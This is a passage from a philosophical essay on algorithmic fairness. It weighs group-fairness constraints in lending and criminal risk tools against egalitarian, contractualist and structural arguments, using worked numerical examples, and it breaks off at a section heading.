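### Accuracy about arrests and accuracy about crime

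All these studies check predictions against recorded outcomes, and the records may be wrong. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that constraining COMPAS need not make it worse at predicting who will commit another crime, which is what courts want to know. The data show only whom the police arrested again. If police arrest Black offenders more readily, a constraint can correct some of the resulting distortion in the data, lowering accuracy about arrests without lowering accuracy about crime. On this view there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because a constraint's effect on accuracy depends on what the system is supposed to predict.

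Suppose that 30 out of 100 people in each of two groups commit another crime, and that police arrest 24 of the offenders in one group but only 12 in the other. A model trained on arrests will rate the first group's risk as twice as high. A court that equalised detention rates might make fewer mistakes overall, even though it would appear to make more when judged by arrest records. It would detain more people in the second group who have no new arrest on record, but many of them did commit another crime.

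The argument depends on how large the distortion is, and we cannot tell that from arrest records alone. Suppose 30 people in the first group and 15 in the second reoffend, and police arrest the same proportion of offenders in both. The arrest records would look the same as they do with the distortion, but equal detention rates would now mean jailing more harmless people in the second group and releasing more offenders in the first. Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted only arrests for violent crime, which probably depend less on whom the police choose to search than drug arrests do. Their estimates of the loss may still be too high, but it would be rash to assume that the true figure is zero.

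### Stricter constraints with worse results

Hu and Chen's proof that a tighter constraint can leave both groups worse off concerns support vector machines, which sort people by drawing a boundary through the data. People on one side get the favourable decision. The constraint limits how strongly group membership can be related to a person's distance from the boundary:

|covariance(group, distance from boundary)| ≤ ε

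A smaller ε makes the constraint stricter. Hu and Chen measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who get the favourable decision, and the decision-maker's welfare by how well the boundary fits the data.

As ε falls, the constraint tightens and the boundary moves gradually, but a decision changes only at the points where the boundary passes someone. Between these points, tightening the constraint makes the boundary fit the data less well without changing anyone's decision. At some of the points, a person loses a favourable decision and no one gains one. Her group and the decision-maker are then worse off, and the other group is no better off. The result is Pareto-dominated, which means another option (here the looser constraint) is better for someone and worse for no one. Anyone who always prefers the stricter constraint will therefore sometimes prefer a Pareto-dominated result.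 Hu and Chen found examples of such results in the *Adult* data, with women and men as the groups.

Their measure of welfare treats every favourable decision as a benefit, which is wrong for a borrower who defaults. It also describes groups rather than individuals. When the decision boundary moves past only one person, no other applicant's decision changes, so none of them gains. When ε falls by more, the approval rate may drop in both groups even though a few individuals get loans they would not have had before. Those individuals could object to the looser constraint, although their groups could not.

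Some of these losses come from poor methods. A common way to make a model fairer is to add a penalty for unfairness to the quantity minimised in training. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) reports that this produced Pareto-dominated models in three tasks, meaning that the designer could have reduced one group's losses without increasing another's. The paper proposes changing each group's weight in training instead, which keeps the model Pareto-efficient.

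Something similar can happen outside the laboratory. To comply with a legal settlement about discrimination, Meta changed how it delivers advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that the new system reduced the disparities that the settlement measures, but also raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer advertisements for opportunities. Meta could also meet the settlement's measures by showing these advertisements less often to the group that used to see more of them. The evaluation recommends that future rules address this risk explicitly, and cites simulations in which designers avoided the problem by requiring that the total number of advertisements shown not fall.

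### The levelling-down objection

Many defenders of group-fairness constraints appeal to egalitarianism. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, point to the levelling-down objection, which Parfit raised against this view in 1995. It runs as follows:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it makes things better in at least one respect.
2. Making the better-off worse off can remove inequality while benefiting no one.
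3. Nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone.
4. So inequality is not bad in itself.

The hospital that ignores its test is a clear example. Its errors are equal, but a Red patient's risk of a wrong decision has risen from a quarter to a half, and a Blue patient's from a third to a half. Both can object. Could anyone reasonably reject the rule that the hospital should follow the test? A Blue patient might point out that the test works better for Red patients. Ignoring it would make her own risk higher still, however, so she has no reason on her own behalf to prefer that. (A few patients whom the test would have misjudged will get the right treatment by luck, but none of them can know this beforehand.)

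Contractualists and utilitarians therefore agree about this case, as they do about the perfect predictor. But they have compared only following the test with ignoring it. If the hospital could have bought a test that works equally well for everyone, the Blue patient may have a strong objection to the test it uses.

### Replies from egalitarians

An egalitarian can accept that levelling down is better in one respect and deny that it is better overall. Equality is one value among several, and patients lose something far more important when the hospital ignores its test. This answers Parfit's objection by giving up the constraint where it helps no one. However, Liang and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which 31% of participants chose to divide money more equally even though this left everyone with less.

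Treating equality as one value among several requires some way of weighing it against accuracy. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues for a weighted sum:

overall value = w₁ × (value of the accuracy achieved) + w₂ × (value of the fairness achieved)

More measures can be added in the same way. Kinney's argument adapts a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the overall rating ranks two gambles as equally good whenever every measure does, it must be a weighted sum of the measures. Kinney does not think the separateness of persons is an objection, because the sum adds up measures and not the well-being of different people.

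That is true, but the weights still determine which people lose. Rule 2 lowers the lender's total accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and closes a gap of 14 points. If the lender values each point of the gap at more than about a sixth of a point of accuracy, Rule 2 scores higher than Rule 1 in the sum. The 73 people in A who lose a good loan affect the sum only by lowering total accuracy, and the fact that no one in B gets a loan in return does not affect it.

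The result also depends on how the designer converts each measure into a value. When Kinney applied his method to COMPAS, the tool at first scored highest for someone who cared only about equal true positive rates, which is odd for a system notorious for racial disparities. After he changed the formula for the value of fairness, it scored highest for someone who cared only about one measure of accuracy. He leaves the choice of weights to moral and political debate.

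Another reply rejects the third step of Parfit's argument. Many people would think it bad for a torturer to enjoy a happy retirement, even if his happiness harmed no one. If they are right, an outcome can be worse in some respect without being worse for anyone, and inequality might be bad in this way. This reply defends the idea that inequality is bad in itself. But it does not help a regulator who has to justify a constraint to each person, because contractualists count only personal objections.

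Egalitarians have a stronger case when they can show that someone gains from the constraint. If people in A and B are bidding for the same houses, refusing mortgages to people in A may lower prices for buyers in B. A smaller gap between A and B might also make people in B more willing to apply. A regulator could weigh these benefits against the losses in A, but she would need evidence that they occur.

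Some egalitarians care less about how much people have than about whether they treat one another as equals. On this view, a person has a complaint when an institution treats her as less important than others, for example by reserving a lawn for a privileged minority. She may have this complaint even if ending the treatment would benefit her in no other way.

The best defence of levelling down is probably that it answers a complaint about disrespect, though this covers only some cases. Suppose the hospital's test works badly for Blue patients because its developers collected data only from Red patients and never checked how it performed on anyone else. A Blue patient can object that her health was an afterthought. Withdrawing the test until it worked for both groups would take her objection seriously and give the developers a reason to improve the test. In the meantime, though, more patients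 in both groups would get the wrong treatment. If the disease is serious, their complaints are surely stronger than a complaint about disrespect. Withdrawal would be much easier to justify if the system only decided who could use a faster queue at a stadium.

Equal standing gives little support to Rule 2, which itself holds one group to a stricter standard than the other.

### Raising the worse-served group

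Constraints that help some people and harm others are harder to judge than constraints that help no one. A designer considering one has reason to ask whether the same people could be helped with less harm to others. The achievable tradeoff between accuracy and fairness depends on the information available, so a designer who gets better information can sometimes reduce both the errors and the gap between groups.

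Suppose that the lender buys records of rent payments for the 100 people in B's low band. It uses them to identify and approve 20 people, of whom 13 would repay. The true positive rate in B rises to 92.4%, almost exactly A's rate. Rule 3 helps just as many people who would repay, but it adds 52 defaults, while using the records adds only seven. If the lender also buys the records for A's low band, and they are equally informative there, it approves another 40 people, of whom 26 would repay.

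| | Would have repaid but refused | Approved but default | Errors | True positive rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 60 | 148 | 208 | 92.3% and 78.3% |
| Records for B only | 47 | 155 | 202 | 92.3% and 92.4% |
| Records for both groups | 21 | 169 | 190 | 97.3% and 92.4% |

If the lender can afford only 100 records, it loses no accuracy by checking people in B, because it would find as many good borrowers there as in A. If it can afford all 300, it should buy them all, even though this brings back a gap of about five points. A regulator who insisted on equal rates would have to stop the lender from approving at least some of the 26 good borrowers in A, which would again be levelling down.

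The lender pays for the records and will probably pass some of the cost on to its customers. Defaulting also harms seven people in B. But with the records, each person the lender approves has a 65% chance of repaying, compared with 20% under Rule 3's lottery, so the loans are much easier to justify to those seven.

Liang and colleagues support using additional information more generally. Adding group membership to an algorithm's inputs reduces the error for the worse-off group, however the designer weighs fairness against accuracy. If group membership is available, a regulator who bans another relevant input, such as test scores in university admissions, makes things worse by every standard Liang and colleagues consider. When the law forbids using group membership, banning test scores can be the better choice. In practice, the benefit of including group membership may be very small. Corbett-Davies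 and colleagues found that including race did not improve their predictions in Broward County.

Collecting better data can burden the people it is supposed to help. Patients have to give up time and privacy so a hospital can improve its test. A lender with no other source of information has to lend to people with low scores to find out whether they repay, and in B's low band four out of five would default. A lender that wants to learn from such loans has a strong reason to bear the losses itself, for example by forgiving the debts of people who can't repay.

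Separate models for each group can use the patterns that predict best for that group, but they are riskiest for small groups, which are often the ones a designer most wants to help. In the Kansas data, Rodolfa and colleagues picked the best-performing model for each group and compared the combination with a single model that had separate thresholds. The combination was no more accurate and did less to reduce the disparity for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the population studied. With so few cases, a model can perform well by chance and then do badly on new ones. When the researchers changed the sample so that more than 20% of it was Hispanic, the combination did about as well as the single model.

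Money can also reduce the conflict. A county that paid for more places could add the people its list had missed without dropping anyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention support services for released defendants and supervision in place of detention. Either might reduce the harm done by a mistaken decision. Taxpayers would then pay to reduce harm that would otherwise fall on defendants and victims of crime.

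A regulator could also rule out levelling down directly. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) warns of a "race to the bottom" and adds a condition to the usual fairness criteria:

risk for group g under the fairer system ≤ risk for group g under the original system, for every group g

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* proposes a similar safeguard, whose baseline is each group's expected utility without any fairness requirement. The rules that such a safeguard permits depend on how the regulator measures harm. If she counts all errors equally, it forbids Rules 2 and 3, because Rule 1 makes the fewest possible errors in each group. If she counts only refusals of people who would repay, it forbids Rule 2 and permits Rule 3.

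The condition also protects only a group's average. A lender that buys records for B satisfies it on either measure, but seven people in B default on loans they would not otherwise have received.

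## Whether a group can have a complaint

Supporters of equal true positive rates regard the gap between groups A and B as a fault in Rule 1, but it is not obvious whom the gap harms. Of the 92 people in B who would repay, 72 get loans and have nothing to object to. The other 20 can object that the lender refused them loans they would have repaid. But it refused them because of their low scores and would have done the same if they were in A, so the gap seems to add nothing to their objection.

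Contractualists consider only individuals' objections, so anyone who wants to justify the constraint to each person has to find people who are worse off because of the gap itself.

### Persons as the source of claims

Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, assumes that moral claims come primarily from persons. Football teams and political parties can have claims because they act collectively, but we have to explain these by the more basic claims of people. From this starting point, Hinsch argues against fairness to groups:

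1. Persons, not groups, are the primary sources of moral claims.
2. A fair selection procedure gives equal treatment to the individuals who go through it.
3. A procedure that does this treats none of them unfairly.
4. Anyone who demands fairness to groups as well must believe that a procedure can be unfair to a group without being unfair to any of its members, which Hinsch finds "puzzling".

Hinsch admits that some people may contest the first premise, but it is plausible for groups such as women or the residents of a district, which have no experiences or decisions of their own. The argument depends more on what counts as equal treatment. For Hinsch, a procedure treats people equally if its predictions are equally reliable in every demographic group, which is a comparison between groups. He defends this standard as a measure of each individual's risk of a mistaken prediction. So he denies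 that groups have complaints of their own, but he uses group statistics as evidence that individuals have them. A supporter of equal true positive rates could try to defend that standard in the same way.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, objects that group averages don't reflect how harms and benefits are distributed within a group, whereas distributive justice concerns individuals. A university could raise a disadvantaged group's admission rate by admitting only the richest members of that group.

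Hinsch requires a procedure to be fair and its burdens on individuals to be proportionate to what it achieves. Those burdens must be reasonable for the most disadvantaged people as well as on average. A low credit rating because of frequent moves, for example, may do far more damage to someone with little income and education than to a well-paid professional. Hinsch leaves the exact limit to common sense and a fair political process. A poor person in B's low band who has no other source of credit might object to Rule 1 on this ground. So could a poor person in A's low band, but a rich person in B could not. Proportionality therefore supports gentler treatment of poor applicants in both groups, but does not directly support equal rates.

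Hinsch comes closer to supporting demographic parity when the people selected will hold power. Senior managers and political leaders make decisions that affect everyone else, and their interests shape those decisions. Each person therefore has a claim that the groups she belongs to have a fair opportunity to advance their members' interests, which suggests proportional representation. A rich woman has this claim as much as a poor one. The claim doesn't extend to loans, because borrowers don't gain power over others.

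### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most group criteria are not necessary for fairness. He imagines that each person receives a coin at random. The coins are weighted, and each has a label that states its chance of landing heads. A second random draw sends each person to Room A or Room B. A predictor reads each person's label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. In the simplest case, the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

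| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads | 75% for 12 people, 12.5% for 8 | 60% for 10 people, 40% for 10 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that come true | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The predictor violates demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equalized odds, although the base rates are the same. Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, it satisfies only calibration. It makes more mistakes in Room B because the coins there are closer to even odds. Yet it ignores the rooms and uses the best available information about each coin. If we moved someone from Room B to Room A with her coin, the prediction for her would stay the same. Hedden concludes that the predictor is perfectly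 fair, so no criterion it violates can be necessary for fairness.

If he is right, Hinsch's criterion is not necessary either, since a prediction of heads is more reliable in Room A than in Room B. The lender's approvals differ in the same way. Under Rule 1, 80% of the borrowers it approves in A repay, compared with 72% in B, because more of B's approved applicants come from the middle band.

The example shows that a gap between two arbitrary groups need not give anyone a complaint, but it shows less about race or sex. Hedden acknowledges that his example involves no history of oppression and that the rooms don't influence which coins people get, whereas a person's race can affect her income, her schooling and how often the police stop her. He allows that a gap between such groups may be evidence of unfairness, though it isn't unfair in itself.

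His conclusion is also about predictions, and a lender can use a fair prediction to make an unfair decision. Hedden compares this with a congestion charge that is hard on poor drivers. A city could keep the charge and cut poor people's income tax. A lender could likewise keep its score and change how it uses the score, and Hedden mentions separate thresholds for different groups as one possibility. Rules 2 and 3 both leave the score alone, so the coin example is not an objection to either rule. But their supporters can't defend them just by citing the gap.

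### The duty to treat people as individuals

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that Hedden's example differs from most uses of machine learning. We can find out how a coin is weighted by tossing that coin a thousand times. A court can't release a defendant a thousand times to see how often he reoffends, so it relies on what happened with other people. Their argument has five premises:

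1. Some predictions about a person use only her own data, and others use data about other people.
2. Hedden's example is of the first kind.
3. Most machine learning, including COMPAS, is of the second kind.
4. The two kinds differ morally.
5. A criterion that is unnecessary for the fairness of predictions in general may still be necessary for predictions that use other people's data.

They conclude that Hedden has given data scientists no reason to disregard the group criteria.

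The fifth premise is sound. A healthy red whale would prove that whales need not be blue to be healthy, but there could still be a type of whale whose healthy members are all blue. The third premise is also true, and hard to avoid. Even a lender that considered only an applicant's own missed payments would need other people's records to know how much a missed payment matters.

The second premise is weaker, because Hedden has another version of his example. He takes any calibrated algorithm, such as one that predicts loan defaults, and any set of people, even if injustice has affected their characteristics, and assigns the people to two rooms at random. The algorithm can still violate the other criteria without being unfair to anyone because of her room. This version doesn't depend on where the algorithm's data came from, so it covers ordinary lending scores as well as coins, but it doesn't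 cover groups that shape people's lives. The important distinction is therefore between random rooms and social groups, and Viganò and colleagues are wrong to draw it elsewhere.

Their fourth premise appeals to a duty to treat people as individuals. If an insurer sets a man's premium by the accidents of other drivers his age, he can object that he isn't responsible for how they drive. He couldn't make that objection if the insurer used only his own driving record. Viganò and colleagues therefore hold that predictions from other people's data are wrong unless a stronger reason justifies them. For example, an emergency doctor should use statistics about a patient's race if they improve the patient's chance of survival.

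Some philosophers deny that this duty exists, and its defenders give different accounts of it. Benjamin Eidelson thinks it requires us to consider how people have shaped their lives through their own choices. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen understands it as a demand to use all the relevant information that is reasonably available. A lender could satisfy that demand with other people's data. A lender that violated it would need to collect more information, such as rent records, and equalizing error rates would not help.

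Viganò and colleagues need a further step to get from the duty to a constraint. They suggest that a useful system may be allowed to judge people by other people's data only if the harm from its mistakes is proportionate across groups, and that equalized odds might make it proportionate. They do not claim to have proved this, and they leave open what "proportionate" means. One could compare each group's losses with its gains. Under Rule 1, A gets 12 repaid loans for every person the lender wrongly refuses, while B gets only 3.6. These ratios are equal exactly when the true positive rates are equal.

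That is a reasonable way to share the burdens of a system, but it doesn't follow from the duty. The lender owes the duty to everyone, including the 73 people in A who lose good loans under Rule 2. The lender judges them by other people's records too, and refusing them does not make it treat anyone in B more as an individual. To support a constraint, a member of B needs a complaint about how she fares compared with people in A.

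### Worse prospects

A woman in B who would repay might complain that the lender was more likely to refuse her than a similar person in A. This is a complaint about her group only if her membership explains the difference. Hedden suggests that treatment is unfair to someone because of a trait only if the trait causes or explains it. When people are assigned to rooms at random, a person's room explains nothing about their coin. But if employers underpay people in B, belonging to B may partly explain her low score, even though the lender never considers her group.

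She also has to show that the lender, and not just her employer, owes her something better. Scanlon (2019), in *Precis of why does inequality matter?*, describes a requirement of equal concern, which an agency violates if it is obligated to provide a benefit to everyone in a group but provides more to some of them without justification. In an earlier lecture, *When Does Equality Matter?*, he compared the life expectancy of Black men in the ten least healthy American counties (61 years) with that of white men in the ten healthiest (76.4 years). He objects to this gap because he assumes it results partly from governments protecting some citizens' health less than others'. He does not find it objectionable in itself that women generally live longer than men.

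Courts have obligations of this kind. A review of Scanlon's book *Why Does Inequality Matter?* gives his example of a legal system that provides poor people with fewer safeguards against wrongful conviction, although it owes these safeguards equally to everyone. Scanlon does not apply this reasoning to risk tools, but by the same reasoning a harmless Black defendant could object to a tool that was more likely to send him to jail than a harmless white defendant. This supports equal false positive rates, at least if the court could protect him better. An ordinary lender does not owe everyone credit, so the argument for equal true positive rates in lending is weaker. It would be stronger for a public bank meant to make credit available to all citizens.

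Equal concern is mainly a reason to do more for those who get less. If one district has fewer hours of electricity than another, Scanlon thinks the supplier has a stronger reason to add an hour in the district with fewer. He points out that if a new disease shortened only white men's lives, nobody would take comfort in the smaller gap in life expectancy. A member of B who objected to unequal concern could ask for Rule 3 or better information, but she would have little reason to ask for Rule 2.

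Many members of B do not have this complaint. The 36 people in B's high band who would repay are certain to get loans, like those in A's high band. They face a 22% risk of refusal only if we disregard their scores. A well-off member of B therefore has worse prospects than a similar member of A only if being in B lowers her score.

### Being marked as inferior

Well-off members of a group may have a stronger complaint about stigma. Scanlon objects to inequalities of status, in which many people see those of a certain race or sex as less suitable for positions of authority, or as less desirable neighbours and friends. A society can mark people as inferior by excluding their group from desirable roles. Each member then suffers from being seen as inferior, and wealth may not protect her. A rich Black customer whom a shop assistant follows around has a complaint even if she has never needed a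 loan.

If a predictive system's decisions contribute to such attitudes, this complaint supports demographic parity more than any other constraint. People can see which groups get good jobs and mortgages, but not true positive rates. Rule 2 satisfies the regulator who wants equal true positive rates, yet under it the lender still approves 60% of A and only 50% of B.

Reducing stigma could justify some levelling down. Scanlon thinks that ending stigmatising differences in status is a good reason to reduce economic inequality even if the poor get no richer. Members of B would gain respect, and each could point to that gain individually. But the regulator would need evidence that refusing people in A raised anyone's opinion of people in B.

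More approvals could also make the stigma worse. Under Rule 3, 48% of borrowers in B default, up from 28% under Rule 1, while the default rate in A remains 20%. People who already considered members of B unreliable might take this as confirmation. A programme that gave borrowers in B a better chance of repaying would answer the complaint with less risk of worsening the stigma.

A policy can treat groups differently without marking one of them as inferior. Scanlon defends all-Black and all-female colleges because, after a history of discrimination, they serve important purposes and do not mark anyone else as inferior. A supporter of Rule 2 could similarly deny that it stigmatises people in A. But the 73 people who lose good loans could still object.

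### Compounding an earlier injustice

Hellman (2021), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that there is a reason against an action if it will compound an earlier injustice. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm* gives two of her examples. An insurer that charges a woman more for life insurance because her partner abuses her uses the abuse itself as a reason to harm her further. If a woman earns little because employers underpay women, a lender that refuses her a loan because of her low income also compounds an injustice, but less directly.

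Past injustice can distort records. It can also make people poorer, less healthy or less skilled, and accurate data will reflect that damage. Hellman stresses that greater accuracy does not remove this unfairness. An applicant who would default because employers have underpaid her still has a complaint when a lender refuses her because she would default.

Equal true positive rates do nothing for this applicant, because they protect only people who would repay. Demographic parity fits her complaint better, since it doesn't let a difference in repayment between groups justify a difference in approval rates. But approving her means giving her a debt she can't repay, which may compound the injustice. A grant or a loan with smaller payments would be a better response than either constraint. When the benefit has little downside, as with a place on a training course, a complaint like hers supports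 parity much more strongly.

Whether someone has this complaint depends on what has happened to her. A lender's decision may compound an injustice against a woman in A whose low income results from an abusive marriage, but it does not compound one against a well-off member of B whose high score gets her a loan. A group constraint would help B and not A, so it can only be a rough way to reach victims of injustice. It is most defensible when the injustice affected nearly everyone in the group and the lender has no fair way to find out who suffered most.

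### Structural accounts

Some philosophers think complaints from individuals miss the main problem. Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, draw on theories that explain racism mainly by unequal power between groups rather than by individuals' intentions. On their account, using an algorithm is racially discriminatory if it harms marginalised people in ways that add to the existing hierarchy. They argue that parity is the wrong test because it treats groups symmetrically even though their positions in society are unequal.

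The harm can accumulate from one institution to the next. Kassam and Marino describe how an algorithm that rejects someone for a job may leave her without steady work, which makes it harder to get insurance and health care and so to continue her education. The next algorithm may then rate her poorly on the basis of accurate information. They also cite the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who argues that jailing a Black suspect tends to do more damage to his community than jailing a white suspect does. For some crimes, Huq would therefore require a higher risk score before a court treated a Black suspect as dangerous.

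Zhang, in *Affirmative Algorithms*, reaches a similar conclusion from Elizabeth Anderson's theory of relational equality, which aims for a society whose members can relate to one another as equals. Zhang argues that pretrial tools should lower Black defendants' risk scores because jail does more to deprive Black communities of what they need for equal standing. On this view, equal accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further, claiming that an algorithm's statistics have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". Structural accounts therefore give the standard constraints little support, even though they give groups more weight than contractualism does.

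They are right that we can miss a serious wrong by examining one decision at a time. Hinsch makes the same point about hiring. If a single employer prefers men, a woman he rejects can easily find work elsewhere, but if nearly all employers do, she can't. She bears the whole burden, though no single employer's decision accounts for all of it. This shows that a wrong may have no single perpetrator, but not that it has no individual victims.

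Contractualists can deal with many such cases by judging the general practice. A woman whom every lender refuses has a much stronger objection to a rule for all lenders than to one bank's decision. The neighbours and children who suffer when a court jails someone have their own objections as individuals. We would need a complaint that belonged to the group alone only if we thought a racial hierarchy would be wrong even without making anyone's life worse in any way. The hierarchies that Kassam and Marino describe do make people's lives worse.

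### Individual and group fairness

Computer scientists often contrast group fairness with individual fairness, which requires similar outcomes for people who are similar in ways relevant to the decision. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two do not conflict in principle. Suppose an employer invites more women to interview, and a rejected man points to women with similar qualifications who were invited. On this view, he and the employer disagree about which people are similar, and who counts as similar depends on why the groups differ.

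Binns describes a college that believes adversity lowers one group's admission test scores by an average of 100 points. It can adopt demographic parity or add 100 points to that group's scores before comparing individuals. Both methods rest on the same belief about injustice. If the college instead thinks the groups differ because of their members' free choices, it can compare the original scores or require equal calibration. An applicant rejected in favour of someone with a lower original score therefore has to dispute the college's explanation of the scores, and can't object only that it favoured a group.

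This is a good account of what a group measure can do for individuals, but it works better for some decisions than for others. Binns also imagines a bank whose records favour men. One reason is that clerks were more lenient when men paid late, so correcting women's records gives a truer picture of these women. Another is that more women are single parents with unpredictable expenses. Those expenses may result from injustice, but they still make repayment harder. If the bank ignores the expenses, some women will get loans that harm them.

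An average correction can also be wrong about individuals. Suppose a woman from the disadvantaged group scores 1500 and a man from the other group scores 1590. With the extra 100 points, she ranks above him. If her parents paid for private tutors and he worked nights to support his family, he can object that she gets points for adversity she never faced and he gets none for his. Binns accepts that a model judging people by shared features always falls short of assessing each person's own case. The college could answer the man by adjusting for applicants' actual circumstances wherever it knows them, and using group membership only as evidence of disadvantages it can't observe.

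## Judging a rule by its risks or by its results

Most people in group B who would repay a loan get one under Rule 1. If people can object to a risk of refusal even when they are not refused, these borrowers may also have a complaint that a fairness constraint would address.

Holm and Loi, in *Algorithmic Decision Making and Morally Permissible Risk Imposition*, argue that algorithmic fairness is a question about imposing risks on people. A lender can use past records of how often its predictions were wrong to estimate the risk of misclassification for everyone it assesses. If a misclassification does harm, the size of the risk is the harm multiplied by its probability. Holm and Loi conclude that an algorithm wrongs people exactly when it imposes a risk of misclassification that they could reasonably reject.

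Their proposal still requires contractualists to decide whether people should object to a rule because of their prospects under it or because of what actually happens to them. Contractualists must also decide which statistic measures a person's risk, because different statistics lead to different conclusions about the same lender.

### Three vaccines

The philosopher Johann Frick devised a case in which prospects and outcomes favour different choices. As Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes it, a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines:

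- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed, but it can't save 1,000 others, whom doctors have already identified by their genes.

Ex post contractualists judge a rule by what happens to each person. Under Vaccine 2, about 1,000 children will die, and it is practically certain that at least one will. A child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so ex post contractualists choose Vaccine 1. They reject Vaccine 3 for the same reason.

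Ex ante contractualists judge a rule by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. They discount a complaint about death by the probability of dying, so each child's complaint against Vaccine 2 is a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death. That is weaker than a complaint against certain paralysis, so they choose Vaccine 2. But they prefer Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3, because the 1,000 identified children would be certain to die under Vaccine 3.

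Frick defends the ex ante view by considering one child at a time. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to one child, Ann, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. Her expected well-being is 8 with Vaccine 1 and 9.99 with Vaccine 2. Someone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. If the government chooses Vaccine 2, it can tell each family, whatever happens, that it did what was best for their child given what it knew. According to Rüger, Scanlon once judged principles by their outcomes but later changed his position, and he credits an early version of Frick's argument for the change.

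Rüger thinks contractualists should reject the argument, though he finds it seductive. He imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. The villain will either shoot at one box, killing a hostage called Zeta, or shoot at the other 25. Those boxes have thicker glass, which will stop the bullets but shatter and disfigure the people inside, lowering each person's well-being from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists would spare Zeta because nobody else would lose nearly as much.

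Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so no one knows who is behind the thin glass. Each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the thin box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante view therefore favours killing the person in the thin box. Rüger can't see why painting the boxes should make this difference. One person still dies to spare 25 others a much smaller harm, which is the kind of trade-off contractualists set out to avoid.

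*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a version of the ex ante view that discounts complaints by objective risk instead of by what people know. This version seems to give the right answer about the hostages, because Zeta is already in the thin box and is certain to die if the villain shoots at it. But it makes the strength of a complaint depend on whether the future is really open. Rüger doubts that objective probabilities of this kind exist.

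### Too permissive or too strict

Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that neither the ex ante nor the ex post view gives contractualists a workable alternative to adding up gains and losses. Before people know how things will turn out, they will usually prefer the principles that maximise their own expected well-being. If the risks and benefits are spread evenly, these are roughly the principles that maximise total well-being, so the ex ante view tends to agree with utilitarianism.

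The ex post view has the opposite problem. Nearly every useful activity eventually seriously harms someone, and that person can reject the principle that allowed it if the worst outcome under some alternative is less bad. The view therefore seems to forbid even flying and building bridges. The philosopher John Broome called this result "moral gridlock", and Elizabeth Ashford, Aaron James and Rahul Kumar have raised the same difficulty. According to Fried, Ashford nevertheless thinks Scanlon's original theory commits him to the ex post view, because in it he judges principles by their actual effects on particular people.

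Kumar and others have looked for a compromise by counting a harm in full if it is certain to happen to someone and discounting it if it is only a risk. Fried objects that the same harm can be certain or uncertain depending on how we describe it. Suppose a flu vaccine kills one person in a million and a government gives it to 10 million people. Each person runs a tiny risk, but the programme will probably kill about ten people. The same is true of Rule 2, which gives each of 200 people in A's middle band a 61% chance of refusal and will probably deny loans to about 73 people who would have repaid.

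### Prospects under the three lending rules

None of these philosophers discusses loans, but both views can be applied to the lender. Suppose again that a repaid loan gives the borrower 1 unit of well-being and a default costs her c units. Rule 2 changes the prospects only of A's middle band, and Rule 3 changes only those of B's low band. With c = 1, each applicant's expected well-being is:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
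|---|---|---|---|
| A's middle band | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| B's low band | 0 | 0 | −0.39 |

Neither constraint improves anyone's prospects, so the ex ante view favours Rule 1. But if defaulting is harmful enough that c is above about 3/2, a loan is a bad bet for everyone in A's middle band, and Rule 2 improves their prospects by making a loan less likely. If defaulting is mild enough that c is below 1/4, Rule 3 improves the prospects of everyone in B's low band. A utilitarian switches between the rules at the same values of c, as Fried would predict.

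The two theories can still disagree, however. Suppose that c = 0.75 and the law forces the lender to choose between Rules 2 and 3. Compared with Rule 1, each of 200 people loses an expected 0.18 units under Rule 2, and each of 100 people loses 0.26 under Rule 3. A utilitarian prefers Rule 3 because the total loss is smaller. An ex ante contractualist prefers Rule 2 because the strongest individual complaint against it is weaker. Frick divides his vaccination case into individual gambles with the same risk for everyone, but *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* points out that routine activities can't always be divided this way. Lending is one such activity, and the theories disagree in this example because the risks are unequal.

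On the ex post view, people can object to all three rules, because each leaves some good borrowers without loans and some bad ones in debt. When c = 1, a woman in B's low band who would have repaid can object to the outcome of Rule 1, but the lender can reply that a loan was a bad bet for anyone with her score. A woman in A who loses a good loan under Rule 2 can object to the lottery as well as the outcome, because the lottery was against her interests from the start, so the lender can't give her the answer that Frick's government gives the families.

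### Refusal by lottery

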